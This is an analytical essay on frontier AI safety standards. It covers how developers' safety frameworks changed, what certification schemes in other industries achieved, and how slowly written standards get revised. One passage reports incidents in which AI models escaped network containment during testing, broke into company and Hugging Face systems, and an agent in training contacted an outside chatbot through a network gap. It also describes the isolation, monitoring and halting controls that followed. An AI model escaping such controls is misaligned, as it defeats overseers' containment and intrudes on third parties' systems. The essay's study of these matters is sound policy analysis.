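Some of the changes that loosened requirements have sensible explanations. Anthropic extended its testing deadline to six months after finishing one round of tests three days late, and argued that the old deadline led to rushed work. It also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Few companies disclose such problems. Still, Anthropic relaxed a requirement after missing it, and a consensus standard would have made that harder.

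The clauses about rivals have changed the most. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By 2025 the company had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Since February 2026 it has made unconditional promises only about its own plans, and has set out stricter recommendations for the whole industry separately. The stricter rules are therefore no longer the default, and Anthropic commits to following them only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too.

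A developer's recommendations for the whole industry can differ greatly from its own commitments. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer show that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. On theft, Anthropic itself commits to funding and completing ambitious research projects on security against such attackers.

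Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful company paused and the others carried on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is strong evidence for people who want a common standard, because the company with the highest-scoring framework says it can't keep the strictest rules alone. Anthropic names standards bodies among those that might enforce good safety arguments in the short run, but it would prefer that governments or other third parties eventually govern all the relevant developers. The change also supports the sceptics, because a committee writing down current practice in 2026 would no longer find the unconditional promise to pause that Anthropic had a year earlier.

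Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework already stated that some protections might depend on what others did. Version 3.0 went further by letting the company cite its risk relative to competitors when deciding on a release. It also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". This lets the company change councils without revising the policy, but outsiders no longer know whom to ask.

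In May 2026, OpenAI split its policy in two by publishing the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union. The company's own approach to the most serious risks remains in the older Preparedness Framework, which can use different definitions of catastrophe. Three months later, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them.

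xAI provides the most worrying case. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber ability, and in August it published a final version without those thresholds. There may be an innocent explanation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't distinguish learning from weakening when a company changes its policy without giving reasons. Anthropic did give its reasons in February, at length. "The developer shall publish every change to its framework and the reason for it" would be an easy requirement to write, and at least one large developer could meet it already.

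### Freezing the frameworks of mid-2025

A committee could have made a standard by copying the frameworks of June 2025, which included Anthropic's version 2.2, OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 2.0. If nobody had revised that standard since, what would it have missed by late 2026?

In July 2026, during a test of cyber abilities, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breaches came mainly from a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focused on requirements before release. It required full safeguards during development only for models at its top level, "Critical", although models one level down needed security controls.

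OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out what the company does now. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the measures in detail. A standard frozen in mid-2025 would have lacked most of them, or at best left them optional:

- OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out.
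- A central control room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever code the researchers have written. If the control room itself fails, the output stops too.
- OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models produce during research and when staff use them. It also tests how easy each model is to monitor.
- The model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.
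- The company investigates every failed safeguard, even if no harm resulted, and any employee can propose making an incident public.

A second incident shows why the stopping time matters. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours. If a rule written in 2025 had said that developers "shall be able to halt training", OpenAI would have met it, because it did eventually halt the training.

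OpenAI also now expects more safety documentation during training. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trial and feedback. The company still treats a full safety case, of the kind aviation uses, as a goal.

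The other large omission is letting external evaluators report without interference, on which every company in the twelve-framework study scored zero. A committee collecting the best practice from all twelve would have had nothing to copy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its own risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This arrangement falls a little short of complete independence, but no framework included anything close to it in mid-2025.

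The frozen standard would have got some things right. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 already had a Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 the company decided its Astra model was the first to reach that threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The threshold's wording was still usable after 17 months, while OpenAI had to rebuild many of its protections after the July incident. This is one threshold at one company, but it complicates the argument that a committee should standardise safeguards first because thresholds are less settled. A threshold described in words may stay usable for longer than a list of safeguards, even if nobody can agree on a number for it.

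Freezing the frameworks would also have preserved some commitments that companies later gave up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind still had its benchmark of doubling research speed and its three named councils. If an enforced standard had included these commitments, the companies would have found them harder to drop, and lock-in would have favoured safety in those cases.

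A frozen minimum would not have stopped OpenAI from taking its training offline or Anthropic from inviting METR in, but no other developer would have had to follow them. A committee that met in December 2026 would face much the same problem if it wrote down only what all developers do, since these measures are new even at the companies that use them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators working inside a company may see or how they should report it. The first such arrangements are only a few months old, so a committee writing those standards now would have very little experience to go on.

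## Whether certification changes conduct or only reputation

Once a standard exists, companies usually want a certificate showing that they meet it. Advocates of an early AI standard expect the audits required for certification to make developers with weak safety practices do more, while sceptics expect developers to get certified and change little. It is too early to tell who is right about frontier AI. But researchers have followed thousands of factories through certification schemes for pollution and workplace safety, and cybersecurity also has long-running schemes.

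### Why certified firms look better

Certified firms often have better records than uncertified ones. The standard may have improved their conduct (a treatment effect), or firms that were already better may be more likely to sign up (a selection effect). Both effects can contribute to the same difference in records.

| Injuries per 100 workers | Year before certification | Year after |
| --- | --- | --- |
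| Factories that get certified | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Other factories | 10 | 9 |

In the second year, the certified factories have 40% fewer injuries than the others, but they already had 25% fewer before any auditor visited. Injuries also fell by 10% at the other factories, so without certification, injuries at the certified ones would presumably have fallen from 7.5 to 6.75. They fell to 5.4 instead, which is 20% lower, so the best estimate is that certification reduced injuries by 20%.

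Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Its weakness is that it assumes certified factories would, without certification, have changed as much as uncertified ones. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for a certificate and replace the old machines in the same year, and the estimated effect of certification would then include the effect of the new machines. Researchers reduce the problem by matching each certified factory with a similar uncertified one, or by modelling the decision to join, but only assigning factories to certification at random removes it.

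A customer choosing a supplier may not care whether certification makes firms more careful or only attracts firms that already are, because the certificate is a useful signal either way. But a floor is supposed to improve the conduct of the least careful firms, and it doesn't do that if only careful firms get certified.

### A code without outside auditors

Selection can also work in the opposite direction, when poor performers join to hide among better ones. That appears to have happened with Responsible Care, a code that the main trade association of the American chemical industry adopted in October 1989. An accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careless companies also harmed careful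 ones.

The code resembled today's AI safety frameworks. It contained more than 100 management practices, nearly all of them process requirements, and each company set its own targets. The section on pollution required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but during the 1990s it never did so for failing to follow the code.

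*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. (This is Andrew King, a management scholar, not the Daniel King who wants licensed verifiers for AI.) The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry.

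Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. So were large firms and firms with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The evidence that membership slowed improvement is therefore weak, but they found no benefit from membership in any of their models.

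After 1989, non-members cut their toxic emissions faster than before, by about 11 percentage points a year, while members sped up by only about 2 points. A strong version of the sceptics' argument implies that members would have slowed down, which they did not. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and regulators may have turned their attention to companies outside the scheme. If so, membership protected companies from pressure that would otherwise have made them improve more.

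They also describe how a shared code can act as a "smoke screen". Without one, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. Companies that join a shared code look alike to outsiders, which helps the worst members most.

Some of the gap could come from measurement, since members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The models also explain only a small part of why some firms improved faster than others. The code covered more than emissions, but King and Lenox left out accidents because they are too rare to be a good measure of how well a company is run.

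The industry told the Duke Chronicle that it had since replaced the scheme's codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

### Adding an outside audit

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, requires much the same work as Responsible Care. A facility reviews its environmental practices, draws up a plan, decides who is responsible and corrects problems. The standard doesn't require it to reach any particular level of pollution or show that it obeys the law more often than before. The main difference is that certified facilities face an outside audit every year. In the standard's early years, setting up the system and passing the first audit cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility.

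In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution law, 151 of which had certificates by the end of 2001. On average, regulators listed a facility as breaking the rules in 11% of the months in 2000 and 2001, or a little under three months out of 24.

Facilities with middling records were the most likely to join. To separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining, Potoski and Prakash first estimated how likely each facility was to seek a certificate, based on its size, past compliance, inspection frequency, and the laws and neighbourhood around it. They then estimated the effect of certification, correcting for that choice. Certified facilities spent 7.7 percentage points less of their time out of compliance than they otherwise would have, or nearly two months over the two years. The margin of error is wide,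 from about a week to three and a half months.

The correction needs a variable that affects whether a facility joins but doesn't otherwise affect whether it breaks the rules. Potoski and Prakash used past emissions, arguing that American air law mostly prescribes equipment and reporting rather than how much a facility may emit. Readers may still suspect that heavy polluters are more likely than light ones to break the rules. The result held when emissions were included in the second step, but it then rests on the mathematical form of the model, which is not a much firmer basis.

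Regulators decide when a facility counts as non-compliant, and all nine whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed considered ISO 14001 an important programme. If they went easier on certified facilities, some of the recorded improvement in compliance would come from leniency rather than better conduct. One of the nine said that very few regulators would simply wave a certified facility through. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a separate study of more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities also cut their pollution by more than the others, which leniency is less likely to explain.

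Potoski and Prakash think ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care because of its outside audit. A company may break the rules to save money or because it doesn't know what they require. The audit makes it harder to get away with breaking them to save money, and the management system helps companies that don't know the rules. Potoski and Prakash present this as a conjecture because their data cannot separate the two effects.

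Other evidence on ISO 14001 is less favourable. Some certified facilities put the requirements into practice thoroughly, while others did the minimum to get the certificate. Only the thorough ones had better environmental performance than comparable uncertified facilities, and certified facilities as a whole showed no significant advantage. A company that wants the certificate mainly for its reputation has little reason to do more than an auditor can see in a short visit. The thorough facilities' better performance may also partly reflect selection, because managers who take a standard seriously probably took pollution seriously already.

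A certificate can pay even when a company's conduct hardly changes. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, followed nearly 1,000 companies in California, some of which adopted the quality management standard ISO 9001. The adopters went out of business far less often than a matched group of non-adopters. The standard may have made them better run, or the certificate may have brought in customers who required one. Well-run companies may also be more likely both to survive and to seek certificates, in ways that the matching did not capture. Whatever the explanation, companies have a commercial reason to want the certificate, separate from any reason to improve what they make.

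### Fewer injuries at certified workplaces

The best evidence for management-system standards comes from workplace safety. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines OHSAS 18001, an occupational health and safety standard since replaced by ISO 45001. Like ISO 14001, OHSAS 18001 requires procedures but no particular safety record.

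The study combined certification records with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury figures for individual workplaces from 1995 to 2016. Workplaces must answer the Bureau's survey by law, which makes the figures more reliable than asking managers whether the standard had helped. The study compared certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, before and after certification, and found that certification cut the number of injuries and illnesses by 20%. It cut cases in which a worker had to change jobs or do restricted work by 24%.

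The study also found that workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so those with the most to gain tended not to join. LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), an interview with Martin Cottam, who chairs the ISO committee on occupational safety, gives figures from an earlier draft of the study. Each additional injury or illness at a workplace was associated with 21% lower odds of adopting the standard within two years, and each case involving lost time with 36% lower odds.

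This doesn't hold everywhere. Cottam mentions two smaller Spanish studies in which organisations seeking certification had worse records than the rest. He also points out that the American research doesn't show what certified workplaces did differently.

The researchers obtained the names of certified sites from ten certification bodies, which had issued just over 1,300 certificates between them. Only about 300 certified sites entered the analysis, according to BSI, the British Standards Institution. BSI, which sells these certificates, calls the research conclusive, but that overstates what a sample of about 300 workplaces in one country can show. Still, a 20% reduction in injuries would be a considerable achievement for a standard that never mentions an injury rate, and it would be evidence against the sceptics' view that all management-system standards are paperwork.

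The evidence is weaker for the most severe injuries. The draft found some reduction in them, but Cottam describes that estimate as rather imprecise because such injuries are uncommon. An AI catastrophe would be far rarer still, so a study of AI certification would have to measure something more frequent, such as how often safeguards fail or how often a second tester disagrees with the developer.

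### Changing who pays the auditor

In all these schemes, firms chose whether to join. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided this self-selection by assigning factories at random, but it tested a different way of auditing rather than the effect of being audited at all.

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to send the regulator a yearly report from a certified private auditor. Each factory picked and paid its own auditor, as companies seeking ISO certificates do. The rules included safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

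These safeguards did not work. Auditors and factory managers said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Factories that disclosed their payments had paid an average of 24,000 rupees, but taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and mostly filed them without acting.

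Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For two years, those factories had auditors under new terms:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
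- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the engineers also checked some factories in the unreformed half, so that Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' readings with the engineers' in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of factories between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the engineers found only 19%.

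Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported. Duflo and colleagues think auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just inside the limit than to measure and document a very low one. So the old audits hid good performance as well as bad, and a factory that had paid for better filters got the same report as one that barely complied. This is a clear example of how a standard can become a ceiling through habit.

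| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | Random assignment |
| Average pay per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Under the new terms, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both halves of the experiment at once and reported more honestly at the factories where the new terms applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

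The factories responded by polluting less. A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten. A floor should improve the worst performers, and the new system did so without any change to the pollution limits.

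The new system did not end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of the soot and dust readings just under the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They doubt that any part would have worked well alone. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep getting work, even with some re-checking. A factory could also bribe an assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the readings.

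ARI's plan for AI verifiers resembles the Gujarat reforms in assigning verifiers at random and paying them through a central fund, and the experiment supports both features. It also suggests that the plan's milder safeguards, such as making developers change verifiers every few years or threatening to revoke licences, would achieve little without them.

### Payment cards and the compliant victim

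Cybersecurity has no equivalent of the Gujarat experiment, and the argument over its best-known scheme, PCI DSS, is hard to settle with evidence. The large card companies require businesses that handle their cards to follow this common security standard. Big retailers undergo a formal assessment every year, while small ones usually fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. The rules are far more specific than those of a management-system standard and cover things like firewalls and the encryption of card numbers.

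The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. In November, intruders got into its network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and by mid-December they had taken details of about 40 million cards. Target's security software had raised alarms, but staff didn't act on them. An assessor can confirm that a company has such software and a procedure for handling alarms, but can less easily confirm that staff will follow the procedure when they are busy.

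Defenders of the standard reply that an assessment shows only whether a company complied when it was assessed, and that breached companies had stopped complying by the time of the attack. Visa said in 2009 that investigators had never found a breached company compliant at the time of the breach. Verizon, which both assesses companies and investigates breaches, later made the same claim about ten years of its own cases.

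Many companies let their compliance lapse. In 2016, 55% of the companies Verizon looked at between yearly assessments were still fully compliant. The share fell to 28% in 2019 and recovered to 43% in 2020.

These figures allow a rough test of the defence. If compliance offered no protection and 28% of companies were compliant at any time, investigators should find five or six compliant companies among 20 that were breached. Finding none would be strong evidence that the standard works, provided that investigators judged breached companies exactly as they judge everyone else. They almost certainly don't, because someone examining a breach already knows how the attackers got in and can usually find one unmet requirement among a couple of hundred. If every breach is treated as proof of non-compliance, no breach can count as evidence against the standard, and a certificate gives its holder very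 little to rely on.

The gap between assessments is a bigger problem for frontier AI than for payment systems. A shop's payment system may change slowly over a year, but within weeks an AI developer may change a model, its safeguards or the tools it can use, so a yearly certificate would often describe a system no longer in use.

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, has a simpler aim and apparently better results. It requires five basic protections, including installing security updates promptly and limiting who has administrator accounts. At the ordinary level, a company fills out a questionnaire about itself, which an outside body reviews. A higher level adds hands-on technical tests.

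The government reports that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims for cyber incidents. This figure doesn't isolate the scheme's effect, since a company that can pass probably looked after its computers already. But selection would have to be extreme to explain the whole difference. If companies that seek the certificate would have made half as many claims as others anyway, the scheme would still account for an 84% reduction. For selection to explain everything, they would have had to be about one-twelfth as likely as others to claim before they joined. Differences in size or type of insurance could explain some of that gap, as could a reluctance to claim for small losses.

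The government's 2024 impact evaluation relied heavily on surveys and interviews. Companies that have paid for a certificate are likely to speak well of it, so the insurance figure is more persuasive than their opinions, even without a proper comparison group. The figure is also technically plausible, because many attacks on ordinary companies use old, known weaknesses, and installing an update closes them whether or not anyone in the company has become more careful. Frontier AI has few protections this simple and well understood.

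### What the working schemes had that the others lacked

In the schemes with measurable benefits, someone other than the company and its hired auditor had a way to find out what was happening. An outside audit alone is not enough. Gujarat required one for years before the experiment, and the auditors falsely passed nearly a third of readings. Requiring procedures and leaving the results to each company does not help either if no outsider checks the procedures or the results.

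| Scheme | Who checked | What else could expose a poor performer | Effect on conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | The company itself | Public emissions data, which the scheme did not use | No improvement over non-members |
| ISO 14001 in the US | An auditor the facility hires | Government inspections | Less time out of compliance, though results vary with implementation |
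| OHSAS 18001 in the US | An auditor the workplace hires | Injury records required by law | About 20% fewer injuries |
| Gujarat, old system | An auditor the factory hires | Occasional inspections | Widespread false reports |
| Gujarat, new system | An auditor assigned at random | Repeat measurements of one reading in five | Honest reports and less pollution |

In the table, auditors hired by their clients seem to have done a reasonable job in the United States and a terrible one in Gujarat. One explanation is that American authorities were better at finding violations without the auditor's help. Another is that more depended on the audit in Gujarat. A factory there could in principle lose its electricity over a bad report, so a false one was valuable and auditors competed to supply it. An American factory that failed an ISO 14001 audit lost only a certificate. If that explanation is right,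 an AI certificate may become less reliable as more depends on it. Auditors would face little pressure over a voluntary certificate that few people ask for, but far more than they faced in Gujarat if a developer needed the certificate to release a model worth billions.

Nuclear power offers a more encouraging example of an industry checking itself. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees, who studied it in detail, credits it with reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox attribute its success partly to the government regulator behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered the plant to shut down. There were also few operators, and they faced little competition because the government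 regulated their business closely. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely.

Andrew King similarly argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes discipline members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. He says they also have clear and impartial checks, often by third parties, and a forum for changing the rules.

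Numerical targets may help too, even without auditors. Potoski and Prakash cite research on 33/50, a voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency that aimed to cut releases of certain toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. Releases fell significantly after companies joined. Electric utilities that promised the government to reduce their carbon dioxide emissions, however, cut them no more than other utilities. Outsiders could compare a company's toxic releases with the 33/50 targets, but Responsible Care gave them no target to use.

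These conclusions rest on a few schemes that differ in many ways, and only the Gujarat study used random assignment. Another reader could attribute the results in the table more to the strength of American regulators than to the content of the standards.

### The certificate AI developers already hold

AI developers have begun to get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI published in December 2023. It requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document their decisions, monitor how their systems perform, and respond when something goes wrong. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, according to CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States.

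A certificate covers only the activities named in its scope. AWS, Google and Microsoft have ISO 42001 certificates for parts of their AI operations. AWS's first, received in 2024, covered four cloud services, including one that transcribes speech. A customer who reads only that a company "is ISO 42001 certified" can't tell whether the auditor looked at the team that trains the most dangerous models. The scope could also leave out unreleased models that the company uses internally, and OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 began with such a model.

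Even a certificate with the widest scope would not measure how dangerous a model is. CEPA notes that certification doesn't guarantee that people can't misuse Claude or that ChatGPT's answers are accurate. A developer with a recklessly high threshold for biological risk could still be certified.

The certificate also makes quite different companies look alike, much like the smoke screen that King and Lenox described. A customer can use Stelling and colleagues' scores for the safety frameworks to ask a company awkward questions, but a shared certificate gives the customer nothing to compare.

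Some certified companies say the standard has helped them. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London AI video company, told CEPA that standards had given the company structure for managing AI risks and data security. That is plausible for a company of its size, and a firm that had no one responsible for AI risk might improve a good deal. The large developers already had risk teams and published frameworks, so they had less to gain from a requirement to make someone responsible.

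Private certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates, and the companies they audit pay them. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006 from 2025, sets requirements for these bodies, and in January 2026 Britain's accreditation service approved BSI as the first under its own scheme. Accreditation gives auditors a reason to be competent and follow proper procedure. But Gujarat's auditors were also accredited, and their behaviour changed because they had better terms of work and knew that someone might repeat their measurements.

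An AI auditor's work is much harder to repeat, because a management-system audit mostly produces judgements about documents and interviews. Two auditors might honestly disagree about whether a risk assessment was adequate. A certificate based on the new American standard would have the same weakness if the committee wrote only process requirements. If the standard also required developers to run specified tests and keep the models they had tested, a second team could rerun a fifth of the tests within a couple of weeks, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and publish how often its results differed from the developer's.

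## Whether written rules are revised in time

An auditor can check a developer only against the text in force, which a committee may have written years earlier. How much this matters depends on how quickly the committee can revise the text and how quickly everyone else adopts the revision.

### How often a committee has to reopen a standard

ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years, then confirms, revises or withdraws it. CEN, a European standards body, uses the same interval, according to its *Review of European Standards*, though a member or the European Commission can ask for an earlier review. A review may change nothing, as when ISO 9001, the quality standard, kept its 2015 text, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ISO 9001 gets a quality check*.

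American standards bodies have more choice. ANSI (2025) offers them three ways to maintain a standard:

- Periodic maintenance: the body reviews the whole document within five years. It can ask for more time, but ANSI's approval lapses after ten years.
- Continuous maintenance: people can propose a change to any part of the standard at any time, and the committee has to deal with each proposal on a set schedule.
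- Stabilized maintenance: the body reviews the standard only every ten years. This is for mature technology, and ANSI doesn't allow it for safety standards.

Under continuous maintenance, INCITS could revise a frontier AI standard every few months. But each revision would have to go through the full consensus process, and even changing a "should" to a "shall" counts as a substantive change that must be opened to public comment.

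Laws that cite a standard can add a further delay. A dated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 42001:2023", ties a law to one edition of the standard, while an undated reference means whichever edition is current. An American federal agency that writes an outside standard into a regulation has to use a dated reference. If the committee then improves the standard, developers' legal duties stay the same until the agency amends the regulation.

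### How many models appear between reviews

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. That is three successors in 259 days, or about one every 86 days.

Some of those releases were small improvements, so larger steps are also a useful measure. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Thirteen months later, it decided that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

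| Age of the text | New releases, at one every 86 days | Larger steps, at one every 13 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 4 | 1 |
| Five years (a review falls due) | 21 | 4 or 5 |
| Seven years (the review leads to two years of rewriting) | 30 | 6 |
| Ten years (ANSI's approval lapses) | 42 | 9 |

The table is based on the pace of releases in 2025 and 2026, which may not continue. It also starts from the day a standard is published. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write, so a committee that worked from the models available at its first meeting would publish a text already six to twelve releases behind.

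Slow revision does not matter much for some requirements. A rule that a named executive must be responsible for risk would make as much sense for later models as for the first. Requirements about particular tests and safeguards do go out of date. Companies can update those quickly in their own policies, but they can loosen them just as quickly.

### How a password rule lasted two decades

In June 2004 NIST published guidelines on electronic identity for federal agencies. Bill Burr, who worked there, had drafted an appendix on how hard passwords are to guess. It measured this in bits, each of which doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. NIST had little data on real passwords, so it started from Claude Shannon's experiments on how well people can predict the next letter in English text. It counted 4 bits for the first character of a password and 2 bits for each of the next seven.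 A rule requiring capitals and symbols earned 6 more bits, and a check against a dictionary of common passwords earned up to another 6. An eight-character password under both rules therefore had

4 + (7 × 2) + 6 + 6 = 30 bits

which is equivalent to about a billion possibilities.

NIST called these numbers a very rough rule of thumb. It expected people to satisfy the rules in predictable ways, by putting a capital letter at the start, punctuation at the end, or "$" in place of "s". It also warned that if passwords had to look too random, people would write them down and stick them to their monitors.

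The examples in this appendix use password-change intervals of two years and ten years, although popular accounts, such as *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017), trace the advice to change passwords every 90 days to the appendix. In the two-year example, the system locks an account for a day after six wrong guesses, so an attacker gets 2,190 guesses a year. At that rate, it would take almost 30 years to reach NIST's limit for such a password, which was about 65,000 guesses over its lifetime. Organisations were already making people change their passwords regularly, and many based their policies on the NIST guidelines but seem to have dropped the caveats.

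Regular password changes were meant to shut out anyone who had stolen a password. Nobody had measured whether this worked until Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, obtained the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at their university. They wrote a program that took an old password and tried the small changes people tend to make, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". The program used data from other accounts to decide which changes to try first.

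If an attacker had a stolen file of encrypted passwords and unlimited guesses, the program found the new password from the old one in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each. At a login page that allowed only a few attempts, it succeeded in 17% of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average. Among people who had made this kind of small change before, the 41% rose to 63%.

Regular changes may still have helped, since the program failed on 59% of accounts even with unlimited guesses. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable system without forced changes, so they couldn't tell whether the policy led people to choose weaker passwords in the first place. But the benefit was much smaller than administrators had assumed.

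NIST issued new editions of the guidelines in 2011 and 2013 and kept the appendix's method in both. Britain changed its official advice in 2015, according to the security blog Bentham's Gaze. In *Revisiting Password Rules*, Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2016) reviewed the research and questioned whether the standard rules protected accounts against real attacks. In June 2017 NIST told organisations that they should not require regular password changes unless they believed somebody had compromised the password. "Much of what I did I now regret," Burr told the Wall Street Journal that August.

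The next revision, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), changed "should not" to "shall not" and banned rules requiring a mixture of character types. NIST needed almost four years, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments to complete the revision, although it covered many other subjects, including deepfakes.

Other organisations were slower to change. The security-testing firm Secure Ideas (2018) was still citing clients for weak password policies, and some objected that NIST no longer required complex passwords. The firm thought that many people had misunderstood the new guidelines. The 2022 edition of PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, still offered a password change every 90 days as one way to comply. Some websites were still demanding a new password every month or two after the 2025 revision.

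| Delay | Began | Ended | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning that the rule worked badly | NIST's guidelines, 2004 | First measurement, 2010 | 6 years |
| Rewriting it | First measurement, 2010 | NIST's reversal, 2017 | 7 years |
| Getting others to drop it | NIST's reversal, 2017 | Incomplete in 2025 | At least 8 years |

The learning delay was really much longer, because organisations had been forcing regular changes for more than 25 years by 2010.

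A faster committee would have rewritten the rules more quickly, but it would not have learned about their problems any sooner, because the people who had the evidence kept it to themselves. NIST wrote in the original appendix that it wanted more data on real passwords but that system administrators were understandably reluctant to share it. AI developers have similar reasons to withhold information about jailbreaks and failed tests. A standard that required developers to publish how often a test had missed something would help a committee find its own mistakes.

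Adoption was slow partly because other bodies had copied the rule into documents with their own revision schedules. The same could happen if a frontier AI standard were copied into contracts, insurance policies and state laws. But nearly every organisation uses passwords, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models. Persuading those few to switch should be much quicker, even if each hesitates to go first.

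### When a security fix costs a product its certificate

American federal agencies that need to encrypt information must use hardware or software, called cryptographic modules, certified under a standard called FIPS 140. An accredited laboratory tests each module, then NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the results. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, agencies must treat data encrypted by an uncertified module as unprotected.

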